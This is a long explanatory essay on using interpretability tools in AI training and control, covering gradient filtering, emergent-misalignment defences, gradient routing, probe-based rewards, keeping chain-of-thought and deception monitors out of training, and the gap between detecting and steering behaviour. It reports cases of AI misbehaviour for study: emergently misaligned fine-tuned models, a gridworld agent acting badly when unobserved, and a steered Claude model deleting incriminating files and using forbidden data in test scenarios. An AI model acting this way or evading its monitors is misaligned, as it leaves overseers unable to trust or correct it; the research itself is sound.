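Suppose the text has one token, arithmetic is the direction (1, 0) and pirate speech is (0, 1). The gradient is (−2, −3), and the activations are 1 for arithmetic and 2 for pirate speech. Arithmetic scores 1 × −2 = −2 and pirate speech scores 2 × −3 = −6. The gradient points towards higher error, so training moves the other way and strengthens both features, pirate speech more than arithmetic. In Goodfire's example, training would also strengthen features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic.

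A user could then ask the model to stop talking like a pirate, and a program could match the request to the labels and block the matching changes. Goodfire also imagines a language model that inspects every update and uses a written constitution to decide what the trained model should learn. It concedes that developers could fix the pirate problem in other ways, such as generating the same solutions in plain English. But its approach needs no extra data, and it might reveal side effects that nobody thought to look for.

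Goodfire calls this way of reading gradients "somewhat hacky". Because the formula multiplies by the feature's activation, a feature that is inactive on a text scores zero, even if the update would make it more active on other texts. A filter that blocks every feature people can't label would also stop the model from learning anything new to them, while one that lets those features through may let in unwanted ones. Goodfire would make the filter stricter on subjects that people understand well and looser on others. That seems sensible, but it would give people the least control over M − H.

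### Why deleting the unwanted direction fails

Engineers can try to block pirate speech by projecting its direction out of the gradient, as they can project a concept out of an activation. Goodfire says this eventually fails because the model learns another way to express the concept.

Suppose later layers produce pirate speech in proportion to the sum of two numbers, and matching the training text requires a sum of 4. The labelled direction covers only the first number. Deleting that direction from the gradient keeps the first number at 0, but the training text is still full of pirate speech, so training raises the second number to 4. The model then talks like a pirate even though the labelled feature is inactive.

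Goodfire's principle is to avoid fighting the training process in this way. Goodfire says other algorithms can select what a model learns. It doesn't spell out its own, but it names several published methods it has drawn on.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced one of these methods, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. They tested it on emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). In the original example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

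*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) summarizes the method. Researchers use either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to find directions that represent unwanted concepts. They project these directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, then test the model without the projection. Using principal components, Casademunt and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment roughly tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B.

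This success is consistent with Goodfire's warning about projections because the training data are different. A model can't reproduce pirate speech without learning it, but it can write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, so when researchers block the malicious direction, the model can still learn a narrower solution. Drake and Eberstadt similarly argue that removing a direction works when it is a shortcut to the training task, but can backfire when the training answers are openly harmful. When they fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from a misalignment direction, its rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering with random directions didn't raise the rate. The result held across three training runs.

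Concept ablation also takes work. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) objects that every model needs a new sparse autoencoder and people to interpret its features. The version that uses principal components doesn't need an autoencoder, but someone still has to decide which directions to remove. The paper also points out that the method's results come from only two models, neither very large.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

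Preventative steering takes the opposite approach and adds the unwanted trait while the model trains. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a version proposed by Chen and colleagues. They had a model answer the same $N$ questions under a system prompt that told it to be evil and one that told it to be helpful, and computed the difference between the average activations:

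$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{+}(q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{-}(q_i)$$

Here $h_{+}(q_i)$ is the average activation over the evil answer to question $q_i$, and $h_{-}(q_i)$ is the average over the helpful one. The result, $e$, is called a persona vector. The researchers steered the model with this vector during fine-tuning and stopped steering afterwards.

Suppose a model matches harmful training data best when its "evil" score is 5. Ordinary training would change its weights until they produced a score of 5. If engineers add 5 during training, the weights don't need to change to reach that score, and it drops back to about 0 when the steering stops. If engineers subtract 5 instead, training changes the weights until they produce 10 to compensate, and the model ends up worse than it would have without steering. This compensation may have occurred in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment.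 If so, their result is stronger evidence against steering away from a trait than against projecting it out.

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. They measured how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions, and how often it gave the kind of harmful answer it had been trained to give. An ideal defence would reduce only the first rate. They also trained a smaller model on maths by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and learns from the rewards they receive.

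The first two columns below average the results for the four subjects.

| Defence during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers of the trained kind | Maths accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 90.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 38.3% |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | 1.6% | 19.2% | 87.7% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
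| Added safe examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 91.3% |

Preventative steering nearly eliminated the side effect, but it also prevented much of the intended learning, except on code. It failed badly in reinforcement learning, perhaps because the model learns from its own answers and steering changes what it writes. The model scored 66.3% before any training and 66.0% after training with weaker steering.

The best overall defence was mixing in a few safe examples. For fine-tuning, Kaczér and colleagues chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than a normal model did. For the reinforcement learning test, they chose examples at random. This method doesn't examine the model's activations, so it is a strong baseline for methods that do. But the results for the four subjects come from single runs, so small differences between defences may not mean much.

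An inoculation prompt tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant, so training puts less pressure on the model to become malicious by itself. It worked better on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) also reports much lower misalignment across several settings. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated models could still misbehave when researchers used the inoculation prompt again, sometimes more than models that had not been inoculated. Preventative steering relies on similar reasoning, so researchers should check whether it leaves hidden triggers too.

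### Deciding where a model stores what it learns

Gradient routing lets engineers decide in advance where a model will store a concept, so they don't have to find it later. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply the gradient by a mask that depends on the training example. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, their gradient is (3, 5), and the mask for pirate texts is (0, 1). The masked gradient is then (0, 5), so pirate texts only train the weights that produce the second number. The model still uses both numbers to make predictions. After training, engineers can delete the second number and whatever the model has stored there.

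Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, routing the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. A second network, given only the half for 5 to 9, could redraw those digits but drew almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

The labels don't have to cover everything related to a concept. The researchers routed the word "California" to a single number in a small language model, and the same number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption. Once one part of the network has learned something about a topic, it helps predict related text, so the rest of the network has less need to learn the topic.

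They also tried to remove virology from a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small group of neurons and deleted those neurons after training. This damaged the model's predictions on all kinds of text, so they retrained it briefly on ordinary web pages. They then retrained it on two texts from a collection about hazardous biology to see whether the knowledge would return. Afterward, its loss was 0.182 higher than before the deletion on that collection and 0.032 higher on ordinary text, so it typically gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on hazardous biology and 3% less on ordinary text. The deletion affected the right subject, but the model could still predict much of the biology text.

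Another experiment tested what happens when trainers can't always see what a model does. A program moved around a small grid and was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The trainers could see which one it reached only some of the time, and the program could tell in advance when they would. Ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost when the trainers could see and to head for nearby ghosts when they couldn't. Gradient routing put the two behaviours in separate modules. With the ghost module switched off, the program headed for diamonds whether or not the trainers could see. With 5% oversight, it did about as well as programs trained by other methods with six times as much.

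Cloud and colleagues call this setting simplistic and say the method is sensitive to the choice of which data to route and where to route it. Developers also have to choose the capability before training, so gradient routing can't remove a side effect they discover only later.

### Using a probe as the reward

Engineers can also use a model's internals to set the goal of training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and checking facts is expensive, so the researchers trained probes to estimate the result of a fact-check from a model's activations.

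Researchers asked Gemma-3-12B-IT questions that called for long factual answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims in those answers with web search. They used the results to train probes that found the claims in an answer and estimated how likely each was to be false. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes estimated whether the retraction or correction was good, and Gemma's reward depended mainly on that estimate.

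During training, the learning model writes a correction, and a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads it. The reward probes read the frozen copy's activations, not the learning model's, so the learning model can influence its reward only through the text it writes.

The trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original, but only with the probes running alongside it and the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Prasad and colleagues attribute 13 percentage points of the reduction to the corrections and retractions themselves. Another 35 points came from inserting these into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Without this help, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original. The original Gemma also hallucinated around 31% less when the researchers monitored it in the same way and inserted its corrections,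 so perhaps half of the 58% came from training on the reward.

The probes detected 56% of the trained Gemma model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those and properly retracted another 36%, so it fixed or withdrew about a third of all its hallucinations. Without inserted corrections, it made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't simply become more cautious. Its scores changed by a point or less on nine of ten standard tests, but fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on the tenth, a broad knowledge test called MMLU.

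As a baseline, the researchers asked Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. When they chose among 256 attempts, using the probes gave an accuracy nearly 15 percentage points higher than using Gemma's grades. But all the attempts came from the original model, so this comparison doesn't show which scores would work better as a training reward. The probes' clearest advantage was cost. The researchers spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064.

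All seven authors work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability technology, and the paper contains no independent replication. Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so if it consistently accepted a certain kind of false claim, both the reward and the final score could be too high. The researchers checked samples by hand, but another team should repeat the experiment with a different grader.

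### Can a training tool still be used for testing?

The main objection to training on interpretability tools is that the tools may stop giving independent evidence about the model. If engineers train a model to get good readings from a probe, a good reading may show only that the model has learned to produce one. The frozen copy is meant to prevent this. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy, but they tested this on a single training run and say that further training might change the result.

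People can check for hallucinations by looking up the facts, so they don't have to trust the probes. That is a good reason to try training with probes on hallucinations first. But people usually can't look up whether a model intends to deceive them, so evidence from its internals matters much more. Success with hallucinations is also weak evidence that a probe for deception would stay reliable after being used in training.

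In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes using interpretability as a check. He hopes researchers will eventually be able to give a model a "brain scan" that reveals a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, try to fix its problems by other means and scan it again, much as doctors use an MRI before and after giving a drug. Goodfire describes this as using interpretability as a test set, which is data that developers keep out of training to measure the finished model fairly.

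The medical comparison works because a drug acts on the disease, not on the scanner's picture of it. A doctor who chose treatments for their effect on the picture would learn less from the next scan. Amodei's plan has a mild version of this problem, because developers who keep retraining a model until its scan looks clean are also choosing models by their scans. A few rounds of retraining select for clean scans much less strongly than using the tool at every training step.

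Goodfire accepts that the conflict is real and suggests using different tools for training and testing. It would train with sparse autoencoders and similar methods, because training tools run constantly and must use little compute. Tests before release can be slow and thorough, so Goodfire would reserve for them models that answer questions about activations and AI agents that investigate a model at length. It acknowledges that all such solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model.

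### When are two tools independent enough?

Suppose 100 models have a hidden fault, and each of two tools misses it in 10 of them. If the misses are unrelated, both tools will miss it in only about one model. If both tools miss the same 10, the second adds nothing. So developers can't tell from each tool's accuracy alone whether the pair will work.

Training models on the first tool makes the second tool's independence more important, because the dangerous models are then the ones that still have the fault but pass the first tool's check. The second tool is independent enough if it finds the fault in those models about as often as in faulty models not trained on the first tool.

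Interpretability tools with different names can easily fail together if they rely on the same assumption. Goodfire notes that the most successful tools so far all share an assumption about how models represent information. If a model represents something in a way that violates it, a second sparse autoencoder won't make up for the failure of the first. Goodfire is more hopeful about tools that can express a wider range of findings, but Anthropic's research on natural language autoencoders shows that a very expressive tool can also produce false claims, so a tool that works differently isn't necessarily reliable.

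Tools for training and testing can share training labels as well as assumptions. The hallucination experiment is a small example of keeping these tools separate. The probes that flagged claims were not the ones used in the reward, and 85% of the claims they flagged in the trained model's answers were false. But both sets of probes read activations from the same original model and learned from Gemini's judgements, so the experiment is weak evidence that separate tools would work for a harder problem.

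Researchers could test a pair of tools by training the same known fault into many small models, then using the first tool to train half of them. They could check the models' behaviour to confirm which ones still had the fault, then give all of the models to a team that didn't know which had been trained with the first tool. If the team, using the second tool, found the fault equally often in both halves among the models that still had it, developers would have some reason to trust the pair, at least for that fault and that amount of training.

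The choice of testers also matters, because an assessor's findings would be weaker evidence if the developer had trained its models with that assessor's tools, however honest the assessor's staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, whose researchers will use Goodfire's own platform to analyze OpenAI's models. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* reports that Anthropic took part in a $50 million investment in Goodfire, so the companies on the two sides of this argument are financially connected.

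### OpenAI's rule for written reasoning

OpenAI applies a stricter rule to another source of evidence, the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Monitors can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026. Under these guidelines, automated graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade the monitors. The graders can still penalize a model for exploiting its test environment.

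OpenAI, like Goodfire, wants to train on some evidence and keep the rest for testing. But Goodfire would use many interpretability tools in training and hold back a few, whereas OpenAI tries to keep the graders away from this evidence completely and so gives up a potentially useful training signal.

The separation isn't perfect, because rewarding a model's answers also changes the reasoning that leads to them. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it measures during training and before release how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Developers who train on probes could likewise keep checking whether their tools still work.

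Developers can also break the rule by accident. Graders saw the chain of thought during some of the training for recent OpenAI models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined OpenAI's evidence that this hadn't damaged monitoring and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. Limited exposure may therefore do little harm. OpenAI has kept the rule anyway, which seems wise because a broken monitor may give the same reassuring results as a working one that has found nothing wrong.

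Goodfire's approach is easier to justify for faults that people can check in a model's output, such as pirate speech or a false date. If training makes a probe for one of these faults unreliable, people will still notice the fault, but a probe for deception might be their only warning. Developers should keep their best tools for detecting deception out of training, at least until someone has shown that a second tool still detects deception in models trained with the first.

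## Does controlling a model require understanding it?

Suppose a developer keeps a deception probe out of training and the probe flags the finished model. The developer has learned something about the model but still has to change it. Researchers often assume that if they can find where a model represents a behaviour, they can also alter it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* that this takes for granted that the direction that detects a behaviour is the same as, or close to, the one that controls it.

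Understanding a model can mean predicting its behavior or explaining it, and neither is the same as being able to change that behavior. A dog owner may know that her dog barks at the postman and that a biscuit stops the barking, without knowing why the dog barks. A vet may be able to explain a dog's illness and predict its course but be unable to treat it.

### Steering a model away from the idea that it is in a test

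When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model often said that a scenario looked like a test. Models that say this rarely misbehave, so good results might show only that the model had recognized the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an experiment with 100 invented scenarios called honeypots, each designed to elicit misbehavior from the model. In one, the model can delete incriminating files shortly before a compliance scan. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in any scenario, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

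The researchers then chose 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, they took the activation for a prompt that described a scenario as fictional and subtracted the activation for one that described it as real. They steered the model away from one vector at a time, at every token, and excluded garbled answers.

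All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Most of them left the rate of misaligned actions at 0% or raised it to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Steering with ten random features from the autoencoder produced no misaligned actions. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the scenarios.

The often-quoted rise from 0% to about 8% comes from the most effective of 14 attempts. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the random features produced no misaligned actions in about 1,000 trials. But the researchers matched the random features in strength only to the other autoencoder features, so the random features are a weaker control for the four vectors made from pairs of prompts. The 8% also doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use, since the scenarios were artificial and very similar to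 ones Anthropic had used in training.

The effect also varied between tests. On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned the test and never misbehaved. Steering produced at most a few misaligned actions, whereas Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. On a test about financial crimes, steering produced no misaligned actions. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement over Sonnet 4.

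Anthropic suggests that steering led to misconduct because recognizing a test may remind the model of its ethical principles. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and didn't pursue aims of its own, which fits this explanation. But steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In the file-deletion scenario, it deleted the files without its usual discussion of whether it should. In another scenario, however, it used data marked "Do Not Use" while stating that this broke the rules, so it hadn't overlooked the rule. Some of the vectors may also represent ethical behaviour as well as tests. The researchers think this third explanation is less likely, because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but they can't rule it out.

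The researchers also checked whether the features could predict misconduct when the model wasn't steered. They used an earlier version of the model, because the final one almost always mentioned the test. They sampled ten answers to each honeypot and looked at those that didn't mention a test. Four of the features predicted which of these answers were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The researchers could change the model's behaviour by steering features that barely predicted it, and they write that they don't yet understand the mechanism.

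They did need some understanding to choose the vectors, since random features had no such effect. The labels gave them a reasonable guess, but they had to test which vectors changed the model's behaviour. Such results may also not carry over to other models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes steering several open models towards evaluation awareness. The steering made them mention tests more often, but the size of the increase varied by model, and Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some steering strengths.

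### Why an accurate probe can steer badly

Probes often do the reverse, detecting a property accurately but giving little control over it. Suppose a layer produces two numbers for each statement. The first depends on the statement's length and whether it's true, and the second depends only on its length. Two true statements produce (1, 0) and (4, 3), and two false ones produce (−1, 0) and (2, 3). The first number alone can't separate true from false, because it is 2 for the long false statement and 1 for the short true one. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the effect of length, giving 1 for both true statements and −1 for both false ones. The best probe therefore weights the two numbers by (1, −1).

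Now suppose later layers use only the first number to decide what to say. The true statements average (2.5, 1.5) and the false ones average (0.5, 1.5), so the difference between the means is (2, 0). Adding this vector raises the first number by 2. A vector of the same magnitude in the probe's direction is about (1.4, −1.4). Adding it raises the first number by only 1.4 and also disturbs the model's representation of length. The probe uses the second number to cancel an irrelevant influence, but changing that number doesn't make the model more truthful.

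In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters to compare directions ranging from the best probe to the difference in means. They set the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But when used to steer towards truthfulness, the best probes changed the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

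In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards saying "I don't know". They sorted wrong answers by how often the model repeated them over several attempts. Steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the wrong answer kept changing, but by only 2 to 5 points where the model kept repeating it. So steering mostly prevented errors where the model's answers already varied, and had little effect on the confident errors that users are more likely to believe.

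Galeone and colleagues found a larger gap when they asked Gemma 2 2B, a small model, about invented places such as Norlandia. A probe perfectly distinguished these questions from questions about real places, but adding the difference in means to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. A second detector, made from the model's output weights for cautious and confident opening words, was nearly perpendicular (about 83 degrees) to the direction that produced refusals.

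The same model also provides a counterexample. When asked for data in JSON format, it always wrapped the answer in unwanted code markers. One direction detected this habit and, when the researchers added it strongly enough, eliminated it. The angle between separately constructed detection and control directions didn't predict which behaviours would be easy to steer. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas (2025) tested 50 behaviours and similarly found that how well a vector separated examples didn't predict how well it steered.

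Some of the features a probe uses may influence the model while others don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues broke a truth probe down into features from a sparse autoencoder. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output reversed 13–27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing an equal number of features that mattered mainly to the probe reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. Some of this difference is due to the selection method, because the researchers chose the first group partly for its influence on the output. When they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the first group reversed 12.2% of answers and the second reversed 8.5%.

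Even the effective features gave only crude control. On 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and four from "false" to "true". This made the model more likely to answer "false" but no more accurate. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar limit for four methods of correcting errors. The models' internals contained nearly perfect information about the right answers, but the best method produced no net gain at its standard strength and fixed fewer than a quarter of the missed errors at high strength.

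But a probe can be useful for control even if its direction is useless for steering. If the probe reliably detects false answers, software can block them or send them to a person for review, without changing the model.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers have also looked for the layers that store particular facts, hoping to edit the facts there. One method, causal tracing, measures how much of a fact a model can recover from the activations at a given layer. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this probability to 0.001. The researcher then reruns the noisy prompt but restores the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability returned to 0.462, the tracing effect would be:

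$$\frac{0.462 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} = 0.5$$

Restoring the activations would then have recovered half of what the noise destroyed. A large effect suggests that those layers contain information about the Space Needle's location.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether engineers can use tracing results to choose where to edit. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they used a method called ROME to change weights in one layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved. At layer 6, the default for ROME, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and most layers showed almost no correlation. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised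 this to 94.8%.

ROME worked so well that its success varied little within most layers. On average, its edits achieved 99% of the possible increase at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. However, the researchers also found that tracing results were unrelated to editing success when they used other editing methods, measures of success and models. When they changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely, the tracing results had some relationship with success, but ignoring them and always editing an early or middle layer still worked better.

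Causal tracing may still be right about where the model stores facts. Information about the Space Needle passes through many layers on its way to the output, so an edit at one layer can probably override a fact stored at another. Hase, Been Kim and colleagues concluded that understanding a mechanism better may not show how best to change it. Their experiments used older models, but the recent steering results show much the same gap between understanding and control. Some researchers still use localization, as *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* does for unlearning.

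### Testing an explanation by intervening

Researchers can compare interpretability methods by using each one to change the same behaviour. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, did this by treating each method as a way of translating activations into readable features and back:

$$z = f(x), \qquad z' = \mathrm{Edit}(z), \qquad \hat{x}' = g(z')$$

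Here $x$ is the activation, $f$ translates it into features $z$, and $g$ translates the edited features $z'$ back into an activation $\hat{x}'$ for the model to use. Suppose $x$ is (2, 4), where the first number represents coffee and the second represents snow. To make coffee the strongest feature, a researcher might set the first number to 1.5 times the current maximum, which gives (6, 4). The change has a length of 4 and the original activation has a length of about 4.5, so the edit's relative size is about 0.9. Comparing edits of equal relative size prevents a method from doing well just by making larger changes.

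A sparse autoencoder already translates activations into features and back. Bhalla and colleagues had to build the translation back to activations for two other methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the model's last step to an earlier activation, so each of its features is a token in the model's vocabulary. The tuned lens first applies a learned correction. For probes and ordinary steering vectors, the researchers simply added the vector to the activation.

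They tested ten topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, on 210 open-ended prompts and four models of up to 8 billion parameters. The first measure, intervention success rate, is how often the chosen word appears in the output. The second is the trade-off between this success and coherence, which covers grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. A Llama model rated coherence, and its ratings closely matched human ratings.

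The second measure is necessary because a method could otherwise succeed by making the model repeat "yoga" forever. Milder interventions also produced strange text. When one model was steered with a sparse autoencoder and asked about wildlife, it described seeing "a yoga class in a tree." *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which one steering setting scored 0.276 on an automatic check of whether the model followed an instruction, although 98.3% of its outputs were repetitive loops.

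In Bhalla and colleagues' test, every probe classified the training and test examples with 100% accuracy, yet the probes steered the models worse than either lens did. The logit lens had a success rate of about 50% and the tuned lens about 60%, with coherence staying near its normal level. On the three models that could follow instructions, both lenses did worse than asking the model to write about the topic.

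The test favours the lenses, because their features are words and success means producing a particular word. When the researchers tried to make the models write in French, they couldn't use the logit lens, because no small set of tokens represents the whole language. No interpretability method worked reliably across the more complex topics and the models tested, and prompting usually worked better.

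An intervention also tests only one use of an explanation. In the example of true and false statements, the probe correctly reads information from the activation even though it steers the model poorly. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose the broader standard that interpretability should enable concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. A probe that can't steer could meet this standard by helping people decide which answers to review.

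### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A larger comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), gave similar results. It tested methods at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. A language model gave each steered answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with a 0 on any of them gets 0 overall, even if its other two scores are 2. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2.

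| Method | Detecting concepts (AUROC) | Changing answers (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | Not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

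LoRA trains a small set of additional weights, and LoReFT trains small changes to the activations. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector both to detect a concept and to steer the model with it.

Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than almost every other method. With the same sparse autoencoder dictionary, choosing the features that best detected each concept raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. ReFT-r1 steered much better, which suggests that part of the gap comes from training vectors only for detection. It was nearly as good as prompting on the smaller model but fell well behind on the larger one, where prompts worked better.

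Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench evaluated sparse autoencoders unfairly. When they used supervised data to select and label features, the autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA. This is a large improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting in the original benchmark. The improvement also shows that poor steering scores can result from poor selection or labelling of features, not just a lack of useful ones.

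Later comparisons still mostly favour prompting over steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tests control over personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Steering can match or beat prompting at the broadest level but falls further behind as requests become more specific. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a simpler steering module to imitate the changes that prompts make to a model's activations. Its best versions compare favourably with other strong steering methods.

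Prompting, the most successful method in these comparisons, requires the least understanding of the model's internals, since the user needs no knowledge of its activations. But the user needs words that the model responds to correctly, so steering should have more of an advantage where the user lacks those words or where they would defeat their purpose. For example, telling Sonnet 4.5 that a honeypot is real might make it more suspicious.

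### Which kinds of control need an explanation?

Someone who wants shorter answers from a model can ask for them and check whether the answers get shorter. They don't need an explanation of how the model does it, because failures are obvious and usually do little harm. The same is true of a fixed output format that software can check automatically.

Anthropic didn't need a full explanation either to test whether Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognizing tests. Steering with suitable controls could provide evidence of that. But suppose a developer *added* an evaluation-awareness vector to make a model behave better in ordinary use. This might help if the vector makes the model's ethical principles more salient, but if it makes the model treat its surroundings as fictional, the model could become careless with real files. Tests might not distinguish between these possibilities,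 because the model could behave well in a test either way.

An explanation is most valuable when a model will be used in conditions that differ from its tests, because it can indicate which differences matter, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. Without one, developers have to rely on having tested enough situations. If a model makes no serious errors in 1,000 independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would mean about 3,000 serious errors in a million uses, even if those uses resembled the tests.

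Developers can sometimes control a model reliably without understanding it. If they don't give a model a way to delete files, it can't delete them, even in situations that nobody tested. They need to understand the computer system well enough to know that the model has no other way to do it, but they don't need to know why the model might try. Removing access works less well against harmful advice, because the model has to be able to write to its users.

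For that kind of behaviour, developers could use an explanation to decide where to look for failures that their tests missed. They should first check that it can predict some failures, as Gao and colleagues' explanation of nested lists did.

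## Which parts of a model should be studied first?

Researchers can't explain everything in a model, so they have to choose which parts to study first. If a researcher spent one minute on each feature of a sparse autoencoder with 10 million features, the work would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 working years of 2,000 hours. A minute is optimistic, because Gao and colleagues needed about a day for each of the simple circuits they interpreted by hand.

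Neurons are even more numerous. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts every neuron separately at every token, which gives 2.7 billion items for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. A person who spent a minute on each item would need 22,500 working years to study that prompt.

Dividing a model into larger units leaves fewer parts to study, but those parts aren't much easier to interpret. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as does a single attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Whole layers are too coarse, and some representations may be spread over several of them. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find better units, but this can leave them with millions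 of features to sort through.

### Ranking components by their effect on a behaviour

If researchers know which behaviour they care about, they can rank a model's components by how much each one affects it. The standard test is activation patching, and the causal tracing experiment with the Space Needle was one version of it. The researcher finds a prompt $x$ that produces the behaviour and a similar prompt $x'$ that doesn't. They run the model on $x$ but replace the activation of one component, $n$, with its activation on $x'$, and see how a measure of the behaviour, $\mathcal{L}$, changes:

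$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - \mathcal{L}(x)$$

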